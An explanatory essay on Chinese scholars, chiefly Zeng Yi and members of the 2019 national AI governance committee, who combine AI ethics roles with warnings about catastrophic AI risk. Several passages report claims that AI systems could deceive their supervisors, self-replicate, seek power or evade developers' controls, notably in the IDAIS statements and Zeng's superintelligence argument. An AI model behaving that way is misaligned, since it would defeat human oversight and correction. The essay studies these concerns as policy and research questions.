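# Chinese scholars who work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk

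## The question, the Chinese terms and the kinds of body involved

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction. His briefing is in the official record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He has also chaired the academy's ethics committee for information technology and AI since 2021, according to the website of BrainCog, his project on brain-inspired AI.

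A few other Chinese scholars combine similar roles. They sit on state committees on AI ethics, which covers fairness, privacy, accountability, human dignity and similar values in AI. They also warn publicly about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Some serve on UN advisory bodies as well. In the English-speaking world, different people have mostly worked on these two subjects, often on poor terms with each other, so the Chinese pattern of the same person sitting on bodies for both needs explaining. China may never have had this division, or the state and the UN may keep turning to the same few well-connected experts, whatever the subject.

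### The division in English-language research

Researchers who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased sentencing algorithms, usually call their field AI ethics. Researchers who study catastrophic risk usually call theirs AI safety, and they ask whether people can keep control of systems far more capable than today's. The disagreement between the two groups became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter urging laboratories to pause the training of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from people who also worked on AI's risks to society and thought the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes their case that extinction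 by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, that physical limits are an obstacle to it, and that work on present problems would reduce the remote danger anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others on the safety side reply that the work has to start in advance when a possible outcome is that bad.

Two studies have measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety research are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties linked researchers in the same field. However, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the separation is less clean than the first figure suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. Discrimination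 and exclusion dominated the ethics papers, and technical failures dominated the safety papers, but opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance were concerns in both. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. It therefore makes sense to speak of camps, meaning groups of researchers that have their own members, venues and priorities and see themselves as distinct from each other. Comparing the topics of Chinese papers will not settle whether China has such camps, because that depends on how the researchers group themselves.

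### 伦理 and 安全

The Chinese word 伦理 (lunli) means "ethics". In AI policy it covers roughly what English speakers mean by AI ethics, plus some topics they would classify separately. In September 2021 China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), announced ethical norms for AI that responded to public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The six basic requirements include fairness, privacy, and keeping AI controllable and trustworthy. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, highlighted the ethical norms' call to keep AI always under human control, which he described as a central concern in AI safety circles.

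Later rules on ethics review have the same breadth. Under the trial guideline that ten government departments issued in April 2026, reviewers look at human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Some projects need a second review by outside experts, and China Electronics News lists which:

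- systems merging human and machine that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake.

The item on public opinion would look odd in an English-language ethics code. In a note to its translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says plainly that the committees are there to confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. So lunli in an official title is a broad administrative category. Ministries put human control next to fairness, which is evidence of how they sort these subjects but only weak evidence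 that the same researchers study both.

The word 安全 (anquan) is harder to translate. It can mean "safety" from accidents or "security" against attack or political threat, and a writer need not specify which. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) uses it three times in the fifth of its AI principles: in the heading, for a quality of AI systems, and for a kind of assessment. New America's *Translation* (2019) renders these as "secure/safe", "safety/security" and "security" respectively. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) calls a Chinese white paper from about the same time the "AI Security White Paper", although the paper's passage on what "security" means refers back to Asimov's laws of robotics and mentions Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, names an English reader would expect under "safety".

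Sheehan examines several official uses of anquan, whose meaning is sometimes clear from context. For years, Party leaders spoke of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. When China's internet regulator began to demand anquan evaluations of algorithms, it was mainly concerned with politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' rights. But in July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system of AI anquan supervision in a passage that also covered food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and it dealt with online content in a separate section. Sheehan takes this use to mean large-scale threats to the public, but concedes that the exact risks remain unclear.

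So neither word in the name of a committee or conference is enough to show what a person works on. Someone on an anquan body may deal with censorship or hacking. Public statements about loss of control, mass death or extinction are much better evidence that a person is concerned about catastrophic risk.

### State committees, UN bodies and unofficial dialogues

China has state committees on AI at two levels, and the national ones advise ministries. In March 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the expert committee behind that year's principles (the Governance Committee) to research policy recommendations and identify areas for international cooperation. Its members draft principles and norms, which the committee issues in its own name, without individual signatures. The duties of committee members can be light. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial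 Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes an older, 27-member committee that the same ministry announced in 2017. Most of its members had academic and research backgrounds. One member, Min Wanli, described the job as giving the government strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. CSET found that, apart from the opening meeting, Chinese media had reported only one event that the whole committee attended. Membership of such a committee is better evidence that a ministry regards someone as senior than of how they spend their time.

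The other level is the ethics committee inside an institution, which vets projects. The *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial rules on ethics review in science from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, require one at any university, institute or company whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. The institution sets up, funds and staffs the committee. The 2025 draft rules for AI, in CSET's translation, add that members should include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Under the draft, at least five members must attend a full review, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, send it back or refuse it. For projects that need the second review, local or national authorities form the expert panel. The draft asks institutions to ensure that their committees work independently, but members still act in an official role for an employer or a ministry,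 not as private individuals.

The formal position is different on UN bodies. At the same Security Council meeting in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres announced an advisory board on AI, which was formed that October as the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Advisory Body). According to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their employers. The report is a majority consensus that no member has to endorse point by point, and it covers bias, surveillance, autonomous weapons, energy use and unequal access to computing power. A seat on the body is therefore weak evidence of any particular view about extinction. The report also proposed a scientific panel of unpaid members, also serving in a personal capacity, who would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities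 and risks. Guterres submitted 40 names for that panel to the General Assembly in February 2026, according to Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel*. Work for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, belongs more clearly on the ethics side. Roytburg and Miller point out that its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics gives firm guidance on fairness but does not engage with long-term catastrophic risk.

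No ministry or Secretary-General appoints the participants in unofficial dialogues. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and foreign scientists together since 2023 to agree joint statements on extreme risk. Scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, convene these meetings, and participants sign by name. Open letters, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, work in much the same way.

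Scholars sign these documents as individuals, and the subject is plainly catastrophe, so the documents are the clearest evidence of a scholar's public position. They are not free of politics, however. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists. Such constraints might keep a scholar from signing, or make signing easier when the leadership wants to join the international conversation.

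Some bodies fit none of these descriptions well. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA's relationship with the government as ambiguous.

### Three hypotheses

Under the one-community hypothesis, Chinese researchers treat ethics and catastrophic risk as parts of one subject. If so, researchers far less famous than the leading names should also work on both. Ethics specialists with no national post should write about loss of control, technical safety researchers should write about fairness, and the two groups should attend the same conferences and publish together. Public quarrels like the one in 2023 should be hard to find.

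An expert pool is the set of people from whom a government or organiser in practice chooses advisers and delegates. The expert-pool hypothesis is that China's pool is small, has close ties to the state and fills every seat. Sheehan gives this some support by observing that academics, more than company executives, tend to make up government advisory bodies in China. If the hypothesis is right, rank, institution and foreign contacts should predict who gets a seat better than publications on the topic do, and the same names should appear on bodies that have little to do with either ethics or catastrophe. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the Governance Committee, was also on the 2017 committee, which had an industrial brief, but one such case is limited evidence.

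Under the senior-overlap hypothesis, ordinary researchers in China are split into separate ethics and safety camps, and only the most senior people belong to both. Roytburg and Miller found a seemingly similar pattern in the conference papers they studied. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels across the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors connecting everybody, and little of it is specific to ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller also sorted authors by topic, not country, so their analysis doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true of China.

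| Evidence | One community | Expert pool | Senior overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers without national or UN seats | Work across both concerns | No prediction | Keep to one concern |
| Scholars with seats on only one side | Few, and they still engage with the other concern | Few, because the same people fill both sides | Common below the top rank |
| Seats on bodies unrelated to either concern | No prediction | Go to the same people | No prediction |

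All three hypotheses predict that some eminent professors will hold both kinds of role, so finding another such professor does little to distinguish between them. For example, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory, serves on several high-level government advisory bodies. In 2021 he also argued in a co-authored paper that an AI able to improve itself without limit would by default bring catastrophe. He might belong to a single community of concern, to a small pool of trusted advisers, or to the few senior figures who hold both roles in an otherwise divided field. The expert-pool and senior-overlap hypotheses could both be true, since the first concerns who gets committee seats and the second mostly concerns people who have none. Scholars who hold only one of the roles are more informative, as are junior researchers who are not listed on any committee.

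## The national AI governance committee of 2019 and its seven members

The Governance Committee is a good place to begin looking at individuals because the Ministry of Science and Technology chose its members more than four years before the first IDAIS statement, so none of them can have been appointed for signing one. The committee had seven members in 2019, five from universities or research institutes and two from companies. The IDAIS signatory lists show which of the seven later signed warnings about catastrophic risk.

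### How the ministry set it up

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan for AI development. The science ministry took the lead in carrying it out, and the committee followed from the plan. According to New America, the committee's chairman, Xue Lan, said it was founded in March 2019. Liu (2019) gives February instead in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, and describes the committee's purpose as addressing the legal and ethical issues around the use of AI. The office that promotes the national plan held a work conference on 15 February 2019, according to CSET's account of the older 2017 committee. The ministry may have announced the new committee there and convened it in March, but this is a guess.

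New America lists the seven members with their institutions at the time:

- Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University;
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University;
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University;
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law;
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer;
- Yin Qi, Megvii Technology, a company best known for facial recognition.

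This choice of members gives the expert-pool hypothesis only mixed support. Xue had already served on the ministry's 2017 committee. CSET names that committee's five company representatives, but none of them was among the seven members chosen in 2019, even though two of the seven seats went to people from companies.

In May 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that the committee was drafting principles, and it published them on 17 June. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. Zhang Xu, a planning official at the ministry, said the drafting had involved online suggestions and expert reviews, according to Technology Times. Like the committee, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, considered the distant future. Its Beijing AI Principles, published three weeks before the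 committee's, covered long-term planning as well as the development and use of AI.

### The 2019 Governance Principles

*New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) describes the Governance Principles as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

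Most of the text under these headings covers what English speakers would call AI ethics. On fairness, the committee wanted developers to remove bias at every stage, from collecting data and designing algorithms to building products and deploying them. On privacy, it wanted organisations to limit how they collect, store, process and use personal information, and to give people a better way to withdraw consent. The inclusivity principle covers the digital divide and data monopolies, and the responsibility principle covers accountability and telling people about possible risks.

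The committee's fifth principle is that AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that people can eventually audit, supervise and trace them. A bank could apply all of this to a credit-scoring program. Better control over present systems might also help with far more capable ones, but the committee did not mention mass harm, extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the principle is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

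The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee mentioned future AI only at the end of its eighth principle, agile governance. After general remarks about finding and resolving risks promptly, it called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI. In the Chinese text, "future" and "more advanced" both describe the AI (未来更高级人工智能). New America's translators attached "future" to the risks instead, which makes the sentence sound more like a remark about ordinary technical progress. The English version on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website is closer to the original, with "higher level of AI in the future". Both translations end with AI benefiting society, where the Chinese text has 人类, "humankind". The original is therefore slightly closer to the language of catastrophic risk than either translation, though it doesn't name any particular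 danger.

New America's translation has 18 sentences under the eight headings, and only one is about AI more advanced than today's. The committee was much less specific about this research than about privacy, and did not suggest who should do it, what they should look for or what anyone should do with the results.

### The 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021 the committee released its Ethical Norms, which it wrote to spell out the Principles in more detail. China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the full text the next day. The 25 articles apply to anyone who manages, researches, supplies or uses AI, and all of these people should meet six basic requirements:

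- advance human well-being;
- promote fairness and justice;
- protect privacy and security;
- ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy;
- strengthen responsibility;
- improve ethical literacy.

The clause on human control comes under the fourth requirement. Under the clause, people should keep full power to make their own decisions, and should have the right to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The clause ends with the general demand for human control that Sheehan singled out.

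The rights to refuse and to leave would protect a customer dealing with a chatbot or a recommendation algorithm. The right to halt a system is closer to the worries of safety researchers, who ask whether people could still switch off a very capable AI that resisted shutdown. The committee did not address this problem and seems to have assumed that people would be able to stop the system.

A further 18 requirements apply to particular activities, and several would be useful in a disaster. Those who manage AI policy should practise "bottom-line thinking", an official phrase for preparing for the worst case, and should study potential risks and set up an early-warning mechanism. Researchers should make systems more robust and controllable. Here the committee added two aims to its 2019 list, that people should be able to verify and predict what a system does. Suppliers should plan for emergencies,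 guard against systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene in a system that goes wrong. These articles don't mention catastrophic risk, though they don't exclude it. The article on early warning uses the term "ethical risk" (伦理风险) for its subject, another example of how much lunli can cover.

The committee meant the Norms to elaborate the Principles, but they contain no counterpart to the 2019 sentence on more advanced AI. On a strict count, one of the 18 sentences in the Principles concerns long-term risk, and none of the 25 articles in the Norms does. A broader count could include the clause on human control and the articles on early warning and emergencies, which would make three articles out of 25. The committee also told people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, which both sides in the 2023 dispute could have accepted.

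The two texts are good evidence that one group of drafters handled fairness, privacy and human control as a single job, and in 2019 added the risks of more advanced AI to it, as the one-community hypothesis would predict. They are poor evidence about any particular member, because they don't record individual opinions. One person may have proposed the sentence on advanced AI while the other six merely tolerated it. Crediting the Norms to the seven members of 2019 also assumes that the ministry had replaced none of them in the meantime.

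### Which members later signed warnings

Four of the committee's seven members signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, issued from 2023 to 2025, according to the signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Xue, Huang and Zeng had done so by the Venice meeting of September 2024, and Gao first signed one at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

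| Member in 2019 | Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | – | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Li Renhan | – | – | – | – |
| Huang Tiejun | – | Signed | – | – |
| Gao Qiqi | – | – | – | Signed |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Zhou Bowen | – | – | – | Attended, not on the list |
| Yin Qi | – | – | – | – |

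The count includes meetings only up to the one in Shanghai. Participants at a fifth meeting, in London in 2026, agreed on a statement about cyberattacks and biological misuse, but Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders of IDAIS among the statement's many signatories.

These statements are much more explicit than anything the committee wrote. In Beijing, the signatories wanted a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, or deceive its creators. The ban would also cover AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Shanghai, they said some existing systems were already able and inclined to evade their developers' controls. They called for safety checks by developers, internationally verifiable red lines, and research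 into systems that are safe by design.

**Huang Tiejun** signed at the Beijing dialogue, which he helped to host. By March 2024 he was chairman of BAAI and a professor of computer science at Peking University, and BAAI was a partner in the dialogue, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Huang is not on the lists for Venice or Shanghai, although BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang HongJiang, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, both signed at Venice.

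**Gao Qiqi** had moved to Fudan University in Shanghai, where he is a professor in the School of International Relations and Public Affairs, by the time he signed an IDAIS statement. He had taken a public position earlier, when he and Xue co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. It lists "Qiqi Gao" at East China University of Political Science and Law, so this is the Gao of the 2019 committee. He and Huang each signed only one IDAIS statement, and each did so in the city where he works. Convenience may partly explain why they signed, but it is less likely to explain why Gao co-wrote a paper on extreme risks.

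Xue and Zeng each signed three statements. Zeng had already warned the Security Council about extinction three months before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues cannot have prompted him to start speaking publicly about it.

**Zhou Bowen** was chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and later president of JD.com's cloud and AI business, according to China Daily's *Who they are* (2025). By July 2025 he was director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a chair professor at Tsinghua. The laboratory was a partner in the Shanghai dialogue, and two of its scientists, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, signed the statement. Zhou attended the dialogue but is not listed as a signatory, and IDAIS gives no reason.

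Zhou has publicly addressed severe AI risks despite the missing signature. In 2024 he presented the "45-degree law", which holds that AI's safety should improve in proportion to its capabilities, with yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an official from China's economic planning agency later cited this as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. In July 2025 Zhou's laboratory released a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including biological and chemical threats, strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators.

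Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, co-wrote the framework and so has an interest in its reputation, but the dangers listed leave little doubt about the subject. Zhou also sits with Xue on the 14-member steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international report on AI safety. Contributors to the report take part as individuals. The total would be five of the seven if it included members with public work on catastrophic risk, and not only those who signed IDAIS statements.

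**Li Renhan** and **Yin Qi** are on none of the four IDAIS lists, and neither belongs to the Singapore steering committee. Their absence is not evidence that they reject the warnings, because organisers decide whom to invite and the great majority of Chinese AI experts have never signed an IDAIS statement. Both men were on the committee that wrote about more advanced AI in 2019, but for the reasons above, their membership is little evidence of what either of them thinks.

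All four signatories held academic posts in 2019, and neither of the two company members signed. Working for a company didn't rule out signing, since Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed in Beijing. With only seven committee members, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Four signatories out of seven is still a lot for a committee that the ministry had chosen for another purpose. It counts against the idea that people who write official ethics rules in China avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, but it does much less to explain why these members engaged with it. The organisers of a dialogue with China would want to invite the chairman of the national governance committee whatever he had published, and Huang ran an institute that could host the meeting. Both facts fit the expert-pool hypothesis. Gao's co-authorship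 is harder to explain this way, because writing a paper is different from accepting an invitation to a meeting, but Gao too was already a government adviser by then. The committee cannot show whether ethics scholars without such a position have the same interests.

### Whether the committee is still active

Xue was still described as chairman by China Daily in July 2025 and by Fudan University's profile *Xue Lan* (2026) in July 2026. Zeng's own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, has him as a member from 2019 with no end date. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a biography for an AI conference in Singapore, also describes him as a current board member. So the committee still exists at least in name, and it had at least one member besides Xue in April 2025. However, none of these four sources mentions a recent meeting or a new document, so they don't show that the committee still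 meets.

It is uncertain whether the membership has changed. China Daily's profile of Zhou, printed directly after Xue's, does not mention the committee, which might mean that Zhou has left. But short biographies leave a lot out. IDAIS described Xue at Shanghai only by his two posts at Tsinghua, in the same month that China Daily called him chairman. The entries for Huang and Gao on the IDAIS lists also omit the committee, but this does not show that either has left. Zhou and Gao have changed employers, but the ministry may have appointed them as individuals and let them keep their seats.

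Under the final chapter of the Norms, the committee is still responsible for interpreting them and guiding their implementation, and the text can be revised as AI develops. But newer rules on AI ethics have come from elsewhere. The industry ministry published the 2025 draft on ethics review on its own website, as CSET records, and the trial guideline of April 2026 also came from government departments. Both set out review procedures, which the committee's two texts did not. Some committee members may well have advised the ministries in private. Even so, officials have taken over at least part of the writing of China's AI ethics rules, and a seat on the committee probably carries less influence now than it did in 2019.

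## Zeng Yi: ethics committees, the United Nations and warnings of extinction

Much of Zeng Yi's work is in his own name, unlike the Governance Committee's unsigned documents. He has published ethical principles, newspaper essays, papers on superintelligence and tests of AI models. Readers can use these to check whether he connects ethics with catastrophic risk in his published reasoning or only holds positions in both fields.

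### Posts since 2018

Zeng lists his advisory posts on the BrainCog website, most with the year he started. He leaves out his safety institutions and his fellowship at UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. The table also includes these, based on biographies by UNIDIR and Responsible AI UK (*Professor Yi Zeng*). "State" marks seats on bodies that belong to a Chinese ministry, a national commission or committee, or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. "Founding" marks bodies he was the first to lead.

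| Start | Chinese ethics and governance bodies | UN agencies | Safety institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Science ministry's research centre for AI development, invited expert (state) | – | – |
| 2019 | Governance Committee, member (state) | World Health Organization (WHO) expert group on AI in health | – |
| 2020 | AI committee of the national science ethics committee, board member (state); National Commission for UNESCO, consultant (state) | UNESCO expert group on AI ethics | – |
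| 2021 | Academy's ethics committee for information technology and AI, chair (state); AI Industry Alliance governance committee, deputy chair | – | – |
| 2022 | – | UNESCO expert group on carrying out its recommendation | – |
| By January 2023 | – | – | Center for Long-term AI, director (founding) |
| October 2023 | – | UN Advisory Body, member | – |
| By April 2025 | – | – | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), dean (founding); Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, director |
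| No year given | International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, director | UNIDIR, non-resident senior fellow | – |

Zeng's interest in AI risk is unlikely to have come from his official posts, although the start dates of his roles could suggest that he began in state-appointed ethics work and moved into safety later. According to a TIME profile by Henshall (2023), he became more concerned about risk around 2016 and began to spend more time with policymakers. That date may rest on his memory, but BrainCog also lists him as a 2018–2021 advisory board member for a University of Cambridge project on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. He joined that board in the same year as his first listed post with the science ministry, and a year before the Governance Committee was formed.

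The expert-pool hypothesis better explains the number of Zeng's posts. Five of them are state appointments, and Zeng told Henshall that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees", which suggests that he had more to do than some advisers. Foreign organisers also chose him. Since 2021 he has advised Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American non-profit.

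Zeng's main job has changed. In January 2026 People's Daily still described him as a researcher at the academy's Institute of Automation, but by July he held a chair at Renmin University's school of AI, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). It is unclear whether he still chairs the academy's ethics committee. He is also one of CnAISDA's leaders.

### The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

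Zeng was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed them, as did an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

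The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most concern harms that AI can already do. Under these principles, developers should make systems as fair as possible, reduce discrimination, and respect privacy, dignity and autonomy. Users should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. Governments and companies should be cautious about applications that could have a huge effect on jobs. The principles do not mention surveillance, although according to Henshall, China's use of AI to monitor and persecute minorities was one of the things that limited its cooperation with the United States.

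The last of the 15 principles, on long-term planning, calls for continuous research into the potential risks of AGI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and "augmented intelligence" (people enhanced by technology such as brain implants). It also calls for strategic designs to keep AI beneficial. Another principle warns against a "malicious AI race".

The Governance Committee's sentence on more advanced AI, published three weeks later, is vaguer than the Beijing text and leaves out the word "superintelligence". The two are still so similar that Zeng may well have brought the idea with him. No public record confirms that he did, and other members could have read the Beijing text by then.

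### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Zeng's public statements about extinction begin in 2023. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, supplies the dates of the two open letters he signed:

- 22 March 2023: the pause letter;
- 30 May 2023: the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit;
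- 4 June 2023: an essay on catastrophic risk in Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper;
- 18 July 2023: the briefing to the UN Security Council;
- 4 July 2026: remarks at the World Peace Forum in Beijing.

His three IDAIS signatures fall between the last two dates.

In his June essay, which is on his research centre's website as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, Zeng defends both open letters. He says they were meant to find a path to AI's "steady and healthy development", not to hold it back. The phrase is close to official Chinese language about AI, and it is a generous description of the aim of a letter that asked laboratories to stop work for six months. But he also writes that developers are obliged to ensure that AI does not threaten human existence, and he concedes that perhaps only a minority had signed so far.

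Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July, according to the Council's record and the note under his own text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). Some accounts give the date as 19 July, probably because Global Times printed his speech that day. Britain held the presidency and invited the two outside briefers, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng said he was giving his personal view, and China's ambassador spoke separately. The record does not show who suggested inviting Zeng.

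Zeng spent only a few sentences of the speech on extinction and most of it on topics familiar to ethics committees. He wanted people to keep control of AI weapons and make every final decision about nuclear weapons. He objected to chatbots that write "I think", because there is no "I" in the model, and said AI should never pretend to be human. He also said governments should not hand diplomatic negotiations to AI, and proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI, peace and security.

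Three years later, at the World Peace Forum, he repeated the central claim almost word for word. He said the risk that AI will replace people and cause their extinction has always been there, because people have not yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. 观察者网 also reports his newer claim that no one will ever build a mathematically safe AI. Zeng concluded from this that people should never let AI make their decisions for them. That doesn't follow, since people sensibly rely on bridges and doctors that no one can prove safe. But the lack of proof matters much more for a system whose failure would be irreversible.

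### Two arguments for extinction risk

Zeng has two arguments, and they start from opposite assumptions about AI.

The first concerns the AI of today and the near future, which processes information without understanding what a human being is, or what life and death are. It therefore makes mistakes that people cannot predict, and would not recognise that an action threatened human survival. It can also worsen hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding between people, control lethal weapons, or be used by someone who wants to do harm. In the June 2023 essay, Zeng called this the more urgent of the two dangers, because there may still be time to prepare for superintelligence.

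Zeng does not explain how disinformation and autonomous weapons would kill everyone, though they could plausibly contribute to a war. Critics of the 2023 pause letter could accept nearly all his premises about current AI and still call extinction far-fetched. He describes serious harms, some of them possibly catastrophic, with extinction as a remote extreme.

In the second argument the machine understands a great deal. Zeng spread it over several texts, including the Security Council speech and a paper from April 2025, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. Put together, it runs as follows:

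1. A superintelligence would surpass people so far that it might see them as people see ants. Many researchers expect it to compete with people for resources.
2. People could not supervise it. Developers now train AI largely on human judgements of its answers, and these judgements become unreliable when the system knows more than its judges. Using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI has the same weakness, because the stronger system could deceive its supervisor.
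3. Its treatment of people would then depend on its own reasons, and nobody has given it a practical reason to protect them.
4. It would learn from how people treat each other, animals and nature, and on present behaviour that is a bad example.
5. People therefore need to build AI that cares about others, and they also need to change how they themselves behave.

The comparison with ants was already in the June 2023 essay, though MIRI quotes it from a March 2024 interview and presents it as an expansion of Zeng's views. His position seems to have changed little since the essay.

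The third step is the strongest. Even a superintelligence that is merely indifferent to people would be dangerous if it had uses for the land, energy and materials they live on and no reason to leave them alone. Zeng and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's observation that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and add that people, unlike gorillas, have a chance to shape the more powerful species in advance.

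The fourth step is much more doubtful. A superintelligence could know everything about factory farming and draw no conclusion about how it should act, just as a historian can study a massacre without wanting to commit one. The step is more plausible for AI that learns its values from human text, as language models partly do, but that text includes many moral objections to cruelty as well as records of it.

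### What he proposes

Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend. In *Super Co-alignment*, Zeng and colleagues argue that one-way alignment of a superintelligence, from people to machine, cannot last. They propose a method with two parts, one external and one internal.

The external half is oversight. People make the final decisions, while automated tools look for places where the AI's values differ from human ones, then explain and correct the differences. The internal half is meant to give AI something like a conscience, in a set order. The AI first acquires a sense of its own body, its experience and the effects of its actions. It then learns to tell itself apart from others and to work out what they believe and want, which psychologists call theory of mind. Next comes empathy, which should lead to moral intuition and finally moral reasoning. All this has to happen early,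 while people can still control the system, and Zeng and colleagues compare it to teaching a child.

The experiments behind the internal half are small. Zeng's talk slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, list robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, a robot model of pain, and "very initial" altruistic behaviour. *Super Co-alignment* cites two later studies of agents that put others' interests before their own. These systems are far from superintelligent, and Zeng and colleagues describe their moral behaviour as an initial demonstration.

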